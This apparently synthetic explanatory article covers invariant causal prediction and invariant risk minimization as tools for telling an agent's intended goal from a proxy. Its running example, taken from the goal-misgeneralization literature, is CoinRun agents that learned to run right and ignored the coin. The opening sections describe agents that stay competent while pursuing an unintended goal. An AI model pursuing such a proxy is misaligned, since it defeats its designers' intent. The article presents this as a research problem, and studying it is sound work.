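# Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization as ways to identify an agent's goal

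## Goals, proxies and environments

Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization are statistical methods that compare data from several sets of conditions and look for features whose relation to an outcome is the same in all of them. Researchers developed them for ordinary prediction problems, such as which genes affect the activity of another gene, or whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel. Researchers have since asked whether the same comparison could identify the goal of an agent (a system that chooses actions), or get a learning system to adopt the goal its designers intended. An experiment with a simple video game shows the difficulty that such a method would have to overcome.

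### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play the platform game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training strengthens whatever led to more of a numerical reward. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Training used 100,000 program-generated levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, beside a wall.

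After training the agents, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places instead. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The *intended goal*, meaning what the designer wants the agent to pursue, was to get the coin. Going right was a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not do so elsewhere. The reward correctly matched the intended goal, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so a reward for reaching that end would have been the same in every run. More runs on such levels would not have distinguished the two goals.

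What the agent learns in such a case depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training procedure to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" plausibly has both advantages, since it does not require picking out a small object on the screen. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained their own CoinRun agents and found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

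### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with a loss of capability, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner and collected one penalty after another.

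Published definitions of goal misgeneralization have different requirements. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour, a mixture of goal-seekers that each pursue some reward function and a mixture of "devices" that follow fixed rules from observation to action without a goal. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new situation and, on average, the goal-seeking mixture gives its behaviour the higher probability. This test worked as intended in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that had broken down. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger problems.

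Shah and colleagues' definition applies beyond reinforcement learning and does not require the system to represent a goal internally. It does require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, in the sense that it could do so after a little further tuning. The CoinRun agents may not meet this condition if Trinh and colleagues are right that such agents do not register the coin.

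The newest definition comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which also formally defines when training leaves two goals ambiguous. The definition requires the agent to act optimally for the training reward throughout training, and then, in new conditions, to act optimally for some other goal while doing very badly by the original one. This is convenient for proofs, but few real agents would meet the definition exactly. The CoinRun agents, for example, sometimes died or got stuck.

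### Environments, causes and interventions

In the statistical work on invariance, an *environment*, written *e*, is a labelled set of situations or data that share one probability distribution, and different environments have different distributions. In reinforcement learning, "environment" often means the game itself. In the statistical sense, the 100,000 training levels of CoinRun are a single environment, because although their layouts vary a great deal, they all come from one generator with one rule for placing the coin. A generator that puts the coin somewhere else would produce a second environment. Splitting the existing levels at random into two halves would not, a point that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes about datasets in general.

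The *response variable*, *Y*, is the quantity that a method tries to predict. For now, *Y* is the reward at the end of a run, and the two features used to predict it are whether the player touched the coin and whether the player reached the wall.

Statisticians often call *Y* the "target". In writing about agents, the word tends to mean what an agent is trying to reach, as when Shah and colleagues write of the "target locations" that their agent should visit. Confusing the two senses is a serious mistake here, because the question is whether a method that predicts *Y* can find the agent's goal. The term "response variable", which *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives as the common alternative, avoids the confusion.

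Both methods borrow their causal vocabulary from structural equation models. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from certain other variables plus random noise. Those other variables are its *parents*, meaning its direct causes within the model. An *intervention* changes how a variable is produced and leaves the other equations unchanged. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge at a weather station jams and from then on always shows "no wind". The jam changes how the measurement is produced, but not the wind or its effects on anything else.

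In CoinRun, the level generator sets the coin's position. The player's position and the coin's position together determine whether the player touches the coin, and touching the coin determines the reward. So if the model includes touching the coin as a variable, that variable is the only parent of *Y*. In the training levels, reaching the wall also causes the reward, but only indirectly, because the generator has put the coin there.

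The difference between direct and indirect causes matters to Peters and colleagues because the distribution of *Y*, given all of its direct causes, stays the same under any interventions that leave *Y*'s own mechanism alone. This is not guaranteed for indirect causes or for an incomplete set of direct ones. If the model contained only the two positions and not the touching, both positions would be parents of *Y*, and neither alone would predict the reward in a stable way. Which variables count as parents therefore depends on which variables the model includes.

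Suppose one generator puts the coin at the wall in 90% of levels and another does so in 60%, and the coin is off the player's route in the rest. A player who always runs to the wall then earns the reward in 90% of runs in the first environment and 60% in the second. Touching the coin coincides with the reward in every run in both environments, so it is an *invariant feature*, one whose predictive relation to *Y* is the same in every environment considered. Reaching the wall is a *nuisance feature*, because its relation to *Y* can change between environments.

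Ordinary training does not use this difference. Its standard form, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error. On the original CoinRun levels, the coin and the wall predict the reward equally well, so ERM favors neither. On a mixture of the two invented environments, a learner that can easily detect contact with the coin would come to rely on it. But if the coin is hard to make out from the pixels, the wall is still a useful predictor, and ERM does not penalize a predictor for being right 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in another.

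Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the same point with photographs. If 80% of the cows in one collection and 90% in another stand on green pasture, a network trained on the pooled pictures may learn to recognize grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. The difference between the two percentages shows that the link between cows and grass varies, but pooling the pictures hides that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that such pooling is often deliberate. The compilers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shuffled together samples from different writers to make the training and test data alike. This discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

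The idea is to keep the environments separate and use the differences between them to tell the intended goal from a proxy. A proxy's link to success should change from one environment to another, while the intended goal's link should not. Langosco and colleagues suggested that learning predictors that are invariant across diverse training environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward. They did not test such a method, but they found that agents went wrong far less often when as few as 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

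The idea needs *distinguishing environments*, in which pursuing the proxy leads to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely for single levels of a game, using the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy ("go to the corner") is also best for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible performance on the true goal by more than a set amount.

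The definition is deliberately asymmetric. It depends on whether training on the level could penalize an agent that pursues the proxy, not the other way round. Moving the reward isn't enough, because an agent can still collect a coin by accident if it lies directly in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see.

### The designer's problem and the observer's problem

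A designer who has a reward or a set of labels might use invariance to get a learner to adopt the right goal, while an observer might use it to find out what goal an existing agent has.

For the designer, *Y* is usually the reward, the features are whatever the agent can perceive, and the environments are different versions of the training situation. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) use this setup in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They treat each environment as an intervention on one variable that the agent observes, and they assume that whatever varies between environments has no effect on the reward. For example, a dishwashing robot should learn to attend to where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

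The designer's problem also allows different choices of *Y*. Zhang and colleagues want to predict the return, the total reward over time, which takes more features than predicting the next reward. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but the return also depends on how fast both are moving. A version in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state as *Y*, and penalizes features whose relation to *Y* varies across environments.

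The observer does not know the reward, so the reward cannot serve as *Y*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) recasts that problem in terms of invariance. There, *Y* is a label that marks whether a step of a demonstration was optimal, and the features are the state before the step, the action and the state after it. Each expert, or group of demonstrations, counts as an environment. In one example, three groups of experts cross a grid to the same corner by different paths, and the aim is to recover the shared destination without mistaking the most popular path for part of the goal. The method assumes that all the experts are performing the same task and differ only in their private preferences.

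An observer may also be able to choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine an experimenter who watches an agent in a series of environments, much as a psychologist might run a mouse through several mazes, and keeps only the reward functions that fit its behaviour in all of them. This version has no *Y* to predict. Behaviour in any single environment may be optimal under many different rewards, so the experimenter uses several environments and assumes that the agent's reward stays the same across them.

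In CoinRun, the right answer depends on whether *Y* is the reward or the trained agent's behaviour. The invariant feature for the reward is contact with the coin, which is what the designer wants the agent to pursue. But the agent runs right wherever the coin is, so the coin's position is a nuisance feature for predicting its behaviour. A method for identifying the agent's goal would therefore be wrong to return "the coin", even if it described the reward well.

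Moving the coin still does not show whether the agent is heading right or heading for the wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which favours "go right". Yet the estimates of the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. An observer who used these estimates as *Y* would therefore have concluded that the goal was the wall.

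## Invariant causal prediction: testing which variables predict stably

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, works on records that each have an environment label, values for a list of candidate variables and a value for the response variable *Y*. It returns the candidates it can identify as parents of *Y*, if any. The user does not need to know how the environments came to differ or which variables the interventions acted on, but does have to supply the candidates. For CoinRun, someone would first have to turn the pixels into variables such as whether the player reached the coin, a step that methods with learned representations try to avoid.

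### The invariance assumption

ICP assumes that some subset of the candidate variables, written $S^*$, predicts *Y* in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, every environment *e* satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}.$$

Here $X^e$ stands for the candidate variables in environment *e*, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\gamma^*$ is a list of coefficients that are non-zero only for the variables in $S^*$. The last term, $\varepsilon^e$, is random noise. The constant, the coefficients and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ are the same in every environment, while the candidate variables themselves may be distributed in any way at all. The general version drops the straight-line form and requires only that, for any two environments *e* and *f*,

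$$P(Y^e \mid X^e_{S^*}=x) = P(Y^f \mid X^f_{S^*}=x)$$

for all values *x* that can occur in both.

Neither formula is stated in terms of causes. The parents of *Y* satisfy the assumption because, as long as no environment intervenes on *Y*, the same equation with the same noise produces *Y* from its parents in every environment. This also requires that no hidden variable influences both *Y* and its parents. In CoinRun, the environments could differ in the rule for placing the coin, but not in the rule for the reward for reaching it.

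### The procedure and its guarantee

Other subsets may pass the same test by luck or because the environments are too alike, so ICP goes through every subset of the candidates, including the empty one. For each subset, it tests the hypothesis that the relation of *Y* to that subset is the same in all environments. Peters and colleagues give two tests for the linear case. The first fits a regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would produce. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) across environments.

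ICP discards each subset that the test rejects at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%, and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

If the test rejects every subset, ICP returns the empty set.

ICP guarantees that $P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$, so at the 5% level, the chance that the output contains a variable from outside $S^*$ is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the test does not reject $S^*$. Then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only variables from $S^*$. Since the hypothesis is true for $S^*$, a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so ICP needs no correction for the very large number of subsets it tries.

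The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so ICP may leave out any number of true parents. Peters and colleagues ran simulations in 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets each. ICP kept its rate of false inclusions at or below 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. However, ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, while another method, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

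### The coin and the wall, by hand

A small invented game illustrates the procedure. Let *C* indicate whether the player reached the coin and *W* whether the player reached the wall. Success, *Y*, equals *C* except that a random error flips it with probability 0.25. (In CoinRun itself, reaching the coin determines success, but the noise makes the example less trivial.) *W* also equals *C* except for random flips, which occur with probability 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2. The player reaches the coin in 50% of runs in environment 1 and 30% in environment 2.

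There are four subsets to test. With unlimited data, the probability of success in each case is as follows.

| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | Rejected |
| *W* | 0.70 if *W* is true, 0.30 if false | 0.57 if *W* is true, 0.30 if false | Rejected |
| *C* | 0.75 if *C* is true, 0.25 if false | 0.75 if *C* is true, 0.25 if false | Kept |
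| *C* and *W* | 0.75 if *C* is true, 0.25 if false, whatever *W* is | The same | Kept |

The entries for the wall depend on how often a player who reaches the wall also reaches the coin. In environment 1, *C* and *W* are both true in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of runs, and *W* is true without *C* in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The probability of the coin given the wall is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and the probability of success given the wall is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. In environment 2, the corresponding shares are 24% and 14%, so the probability of the coin given the wall is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and the probability of success is about 0.57. Runs that miss the wall have almost the same probability of success in both environments, so only the runs that reach it reveal that the wall does not predict success stably.

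The surviving subsets are {*C*} and {*C*, *W*}. They have *C* in common, and ICP returns *C*.

Because *Y* is success, this answers the designer's question and not the observer's.

Ordinary regression on both variables would also have found the coin here, since *W* adds nothing once *C* is known. The two methods give different results when one of the candidates is an effect of *Y*, such as a sound that plays after each reward in a game. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a yes-or-no response, one parent and one effect, where the environment shifts both the parent and the effect. Both variables together predict *Y* better than the parent alone, so ordinary regression would keep both. But only the model that uses just the parent is stable across the two environments.

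Two changes to the coin example leave ICP with no answer. In the first, *W* always equals *C*, as it nearly did in the original CoinRun levels. Then {*C*}, {*W*} and {*C*, *W*} all pass, because each contains the same information. {*C*} and {*W*} have no member in common, so ICP returns the empty set.

If the original flips are restored but the player reaches the coin in 50% of runs in both environments, success is equally frequent in both, and the empty set passes. ICP again returns nothing, because it takes the intersection of all the sets that pass. The wall's relation to success still changes, from 0.70 in environment 1 to 0.65 in environment 2, so the environments show that the wall is an unstable predictor, but they contain no evidence that the coin matters.

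In both cases the data fit more than one account of what *Y* depends on, and ICP returns an empty set where ordinary regression would still produce coefficients. An empty set means that ICP has not established any parent of *Y*, though *Y* may still have some.

Small samples have the same effect. With 50 runs per environment, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect the difference between 50% and 40% more than four times out of five, and ICP would usually return nothing. With 400 runs, it would fail about one time in five.

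When the intersection is empty, the surviving subsets can still be informative. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) proposes reporting "defining sets", the smallest groups of variables that have at least one member in every surviving subset. When the wall always equals the coin, {*C*, *W*} is such a group, and we can conclude with ICP's usual confidence that at least one of the two is a parent. The paper gives a real example using data on national fertility rates, with continents as environments. Three subsets passed, and no variable was in all three. Infant mortality and mortality under the age of five, which are highly correlated, formed a defining set. If the method's assumptions held, at least one of them was a cause of fertility, but the data could not show which.

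### Which environments reveal all the parents

Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, ICP finds every parent in linear models with Gaussian noise under any of three kinds of intervention. In the first, experimenters fix each variable other than *Y* at a set value, alone, in at least one experiment. The second follows the same pattern but changes each variable's noise instead of fixing its value. The third needs only two environments, the second of which randomly rescales or shifts the noise of every variable except *Y* at once.

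The first kind also requires the fixed value to differ from the variable's usual average. To see why, suppose *Y* is the sum of two parents plus noise, and the second parent is minus the first plus its own noise. The first parent's direct effect on *Y* cancels its effect through the second. If all the noise terms average zero and the two parents' noise terms have the same distribution, setting either parent to zero doesn't change the distribution of *Y*. The empty set therefore passes, and ICP returns nothing even though there was an experiment on each parent.

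These conditions are sufficient, but ICP often needs less. A second theorem shows that a single intervention can be enough if it acts on the "youngest" parent, one that influences no other parent, and all the other parents directly influence that parent. This holds for all coefficients except a negligible set of finely balanced ones.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, derived an exact formula for what ICP returns with unlimited data. ICP returns a parent of *Y* if and only if the environment acts directly on that parent or on one of its children that is also an ancestor of *Y* (a direct or indirect cause). In the first version of the coin game, the environment changes how often the player reaches the coin, so ICP returns the coin. In the version with equal coin frequencies, the environment acts only on the wall, which is not a cause of *Y* in this model, so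 ICP returns nothing.

The formula does not cover the version in which the wall always equals the coin, because it assumes "faithfulness". This means that the data contain no independences beyond those that follow from the causal graph (the diagram of which variable directly influences which). A perfect copy violates this assumption, because once *W* is known, *C* gives no further information about *Y*. ICP's guarantee against false inclusions does not need faithfulness and holds in all three versions.

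*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) describes ICP's output in practice as often empty or limited to a very small subset of the target variable's parents. Mogensen and colleagues attribute this to environments that act on too few variables or on uninformative ones.

### Gene deletions in yeast

In their main test on real data, Peters and colleagues tried to find, for each of 6,170 yeast genes, which other genes influence its activity. They used measurements of the genes' activity from two environments. The first consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the second of 1,479 samples, each from a strain in which biologists had deleted a single known gene.

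The deletions also let the researchers check ICP's answers. If ICP named gene A as a cause of gene B, they counted the pair as correct if gene B's activity in the strain without gene A was in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. To avoid checking ICP against data it had already used, they split the deletion strains into three groups and judged whether a gene was a cause using only data from the two groups that did not include its own deletion. They also left out any strain in which the response gene was missing, since that would have been an intervention on *Y*.

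A full search would have been far too large, so for each response gene the researchers used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidates, tested subsets of at most three, and kept only results that identified a single cause. ICP produced eight pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand tries. Among the eight highest-ranked pairs from each competing method, two methods that reconstruct causal graphs each got two right, and ranking by correlation got one or two.

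This is good evidence that stability across environments provides causal information that correlation lacks, but it comes from only eight pairs. The result also depended on a filter that dropped genes for which no subset fitted the data well. With a looser filter, ICP selected 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct. At the significance level used, the chance of even one false pair would have been about 1% if all the assumptions had held. Two apparent errors out of eight suggest that some assumption failed, although Peters and colleagues note that noise in the check could also make a true pair look false. The check also doesn't confirm that a cause is direct, since deleting an indirect cause would change the activity of the response gene too.

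Mogensen and colleagues later analyzed the same data with a less conservative method that looks for ancestors of *Y* as well as parents. It returned 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct by the same criterion. That is one more correct pair and 14 more incorrect pairs than ICP returned.

### Beyond straight lines

The linear test can go wrong when the true relation is nonlinear. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a case in which *Y* has one parent and one effect, and the nonlinear relations balance so that the only subset to pass a linear test contains both. ICP then incorrectly identifies the effect as a cause, and its guarantee fails. This example needs careful tuning, but in a less contrived one, the linear test rejects the true parents and accepts a more distant cause instead.

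Their remedy is to test the general version of the assumption, that *Y* is independent of the environment label once the variables in the subset are known. They compared six such tests. One that did consistently well fits a flexible model to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments. In simulations, all six kept false inclusions below the 5% level on average, but they often missed parents. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between the output and the true parents) to 1 (a perfect match), the best results were about a third for a variable with one parent and about a tenth for a variable with three.

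Part of the difficulty is unavoidable because, as Kook and colleagues explain, when any of the known variables is continuous, no test of this kind can both stay within its stated error rate in all cases and have a useful chance of detecting a real difference. Every practical test must therefore assume something about the form of the relation. Their version covers yes-or-no responses, counts, and survival times that are only partly observed, and assumes that the relation of *Y* to its parents belongs to a broad family of regression models.

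When environments differ greatly, a test can wrongly reject the true parents. Strong interventions push the environments into separate ranges of the candidate variables, and that separation can make a test falsely detect a change in how *Y* responds. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, measured how often several tests rejected the true parents at a nominal rate of 5%. One natural design rejected them in 49% of trials on linear data, and another in 100%. The best design reduced the rate to between 6% and 9%. ICP's guarantee depends on the test not rejecting the true parents, so these errors weaken it.

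### Smallest invariant sets

In the coin game, both {*C*} and {*C*, *W*} passed, so passing the test does not single out the parents. Patel works out that, with unlimited data, if no environment intervenes on *Y*'s mechanism and two further conditions hold, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all of *Y*'s parents and none of *Y*'s descendants (the variables that *Y* influences directly or indirectly). The parents are then the unique smallest invariant set. Adding any variable that is not a descendant to the parents gives another invariant set, which no amount of data will rule out.

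The first condition, "descendant activation", requires that for every subset containing a descendant of *Y*, *Y*'s relationship to that subset differs between at least two environments. The second, "parent activation", requires the same for every subset that leaves out a parent. Both versions of the coin game in which ICP returned nothing violate parent activation. When the wall always equals the coin, {*W*} leaves out the parent and still passes, so there are two smallest invariant sets, {*C*} and {*W*}. When the coin frequency is the same in both environments, the empty set passes, so it is the smallest invariant set.

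Shifting every parent is not quite enough to guarantee the second condition. For example, if the response levels off at high values, a large shift in one parent can push the response into the flat region, where changes in the other parents no longer show. Patel notes that data cannot rule out such masking.

This suggests an alternative rule, returning the smallest subset that passes instead of the intersection. With unlimited data, the two rules agree whenever Patel's conditions hold. In practice, the smallest-set rule is more fragile, because one wrongly accepted small subset determines the output. In simulations with 1,000 candidate variables, four parents and 2,000 samples, it included 0.62 false variables per run on average, while the intersection rule included none. The smallest-set rule's output overlapped somewhat more with the true parents, scoring 0.50 versus 0.41 on the scale from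 0 to 1. With 1,000 samples, even the intersection rule included 0.38 false variables per run, because the test sometimes rejected the true parents.

Mogensen and colleagues had already defined minimally invariant sets in 2022 as invariant sets with no smaller invariant set inside them. They proved that, with unlimited data, the union of all such sets contains only ancestors of *Y* and includes everything that ICP would return. The union recovers more than ICP's intersection does, but the proof relies on faithfulness. In the game where the wall always equals the coin, the union is {*C*, *W*}, which includes the wall even though it is not a cause of *Y* in the model. ICP returns the empty set in this game, which is safer for a designer who wants to keep proxies out.

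### The cost of the search

With *p* candidate variables there are $2^p$ subsets to test, or 1,024 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty. Peters and colleagues ran the full search on records of 4,739 American school pupils to find what influences whether a pupil earns a college degree. The two environments were pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. Of the 8,192 subsets, 1,565 passed. Only two variables had a clear effect in all 1,565, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree.

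The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if the subsets accepted so far have no variable in common, since the answer is empty in either case. A non-empty answer generally requires the full search, unless the researcher limits the size of the subsets or screens the candidates beforehand, as in the yeast study. Screening may remove a parent, which ICP then cannot recover.

Building up the set one variable at a time is much faster but unreliable. Fokoué (2026), in *sHAIL-Causal*, found that this greedy search missed the true parents even when the environments shifted all of them. The measured stability of a set does not improve steadily as the right variables are added, so the search can make a wrong choice early. Starting with an exhaustive search over small blocks of variables and using a better-calibrated acceptance threshold solved the problem in simulations with enough data.

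No shortcut is likely to work in every case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. The simplified problem is to decide, given two environments and the exact correlations among all the variables in each, whether any subset of variables has a best linear prediction of *Y* that is the same in both environments and not simply zero. A fast method for this would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many puzzles and scheduling tasks, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. The problem stays hard when the environments are varied enough to determine the answer, and also under the stricter form of invariance that ICP tests. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the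 correlations are known exactly.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the causal graph, since Mogensen and colleagues' formula gives ICP's output quickly when the graph is known. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. Gu and colleagues propose a method that penalizes each variable according to how much predictions that use it vary between environments, and that limits the size of the subsets it examines. It finds the stable predictors with a manageable amount of computation if the relations among the variables have a suitably simple structure, which the user does not need to know in advance.

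## Invariant risk minimization: learning features that predict stably

ICP must be given a list of candidate variables, which raw images and text do not provide. A given pixel in CoinRun may show part of the coin in one frame and part of a wall in the next, so no fixed set of pixels is a parent of the reward. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the causal relations in a photograph hold between the objects photographed, not between the pixels. Text has a similar problem, since what "good" contributes to a review depends on whether "not" comes before it. Even if pixels were suitable candidates, an MNIST digit has 784 of them, far too many for ICP to search through their subsets.

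*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps ICP's central idea that the relation between the right features and *Y* is the same in every environment. But IRM trains a neural network on the raw data to learn the features and the prediction rule together.

### The two-level objective

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. The *representation*, written $\Phi$, turns the raw input *X* into features, and the *classifier*, written *w*, turns the features into a prediction of *Y*. (The word "classifier" applies here even when *Y* is a number.) The full predictor is $w\circ\Phi$, meaning $\Phi$ first and then *w*. Its *risk* in environment *e*, written $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$, is its average error there. IRM solves

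$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The sum on the left is the total error, as in ERM, and IRM adds the constraint. Here $\bar w$ ranges over all classifiers that could be placed on top of the same representation, and the constraint requires that none of them does better than *w* in any environment. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint requires solving a separate minimization for each environment.

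In the example of cows on pasture, suppose $\Phi$ encodes only whether the picture contains grass. The best classifier for the collection with 90% of its cows on grass gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the collection with 80%, so no single *w* is best in both. If $\Phi$ instead encodes the animal's shape, one classifier can be best in both.

With the usual measures of error, the best classifier predicts the average of *Y* given the features. The constraint is then equivalent to a condition on conditional expectations. For any two training environments *e* and *f*,

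$$E[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = E[Y^f \mid \Phi(X^f)=h]$$

for every feature value *h* that occurs in both. ICP's general version requires the whole distribution of *Y* given the features to match, and IRM requires only the average to match. For a yes-or-no response the two conditions are the same, because the average is the probability of "yes". For a numerical response, IRM tolerates environments in which *Y* is noisier than in others.

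### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model that has one cause of *Y* and one effect:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The cause is $X_1$ and the effect is $X_2$. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Fitting a linear regression separately in each gives the following coefficients. (The paper's own formulas write $\sigma$ where they mean the variance.)

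| Features used | Formula | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: weight on the cause | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: weight on the effect | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. But it is by far the least accurate, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing on both variables brings the error below 1 in each environment, because the effect is nearly a copy of *Y*.

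With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM therefore gives the effect a weight of about 0.94 and the cause a weight of about 0.06. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, ERM's prediction is close to 940,000, whatever *Y* is. The intervention would not change the prediction of a model that uses only the cause.

ICP cannot identify the cause of *Y* in this example. When *Y* is predicted from its cause, $X_1$, the residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP's test rejects $X_1$. It rejects every other subset too, and ICP returns the empty set. The example violates ICP's assumptions, because a change in *Y*'s noise is an intervention on *Y*. IRM's condition still holds, because the average of *Y* given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments.

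### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Checking the constraint at every training step takes too much computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty for each environment in which *w* is not the best classifier.

The slope of the error with respect to *w* is a better penalty than the distance between *w* and the best classifier. Suppose the representation passes on the cause unchanged and multiplies the effect by a number *c*. The ideal value is *c* = 0, which removes the effect. At *c* = 0.001, however, the best classifier can undo the shrinking with a coefficient a thousand times as large. The distance is therefore very large right next to the ideal value, and training in small steps would move *c* away from it. The slope, by contrast, changes smoothly as *c* approaches zero, and it is zero if *w* is already the best linear classifier.

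This leaves a loophole. Dividing all the features by a thousand and multiplying *w* by a thousand leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the slope much smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing *w* at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\,R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\,\Big].$$

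The symbol $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the slope with respect to *w* at *w* = 1, and the vertical bars with the exponent mean its squared size. The number $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

If the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the slope is $-2\,E[(Y^e-\Phi(X^e))\,\Phi(X^e)]$. The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in environment $e$. IRMv1 therefore penalizes predictions that are too large in some environments and too small in others.

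In the example with the cause and the effect, this question is enough to find the right answer. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the slope is zero when

$$\sigma^2\,(a+2b-a^2-2ab-2b^2)=b^2.$$

The left side is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and the right side does not depend on it, so the equation can hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if both sides are zero. Then *b* = 0, and *a* is either 0 or 1. With *a* = 0 the predictor ignores its input, and its total error over the two environments is 60. With *a* = 1 it uses only the cause, and its total error is 30, so the error term in IRMv1 selects this solution.

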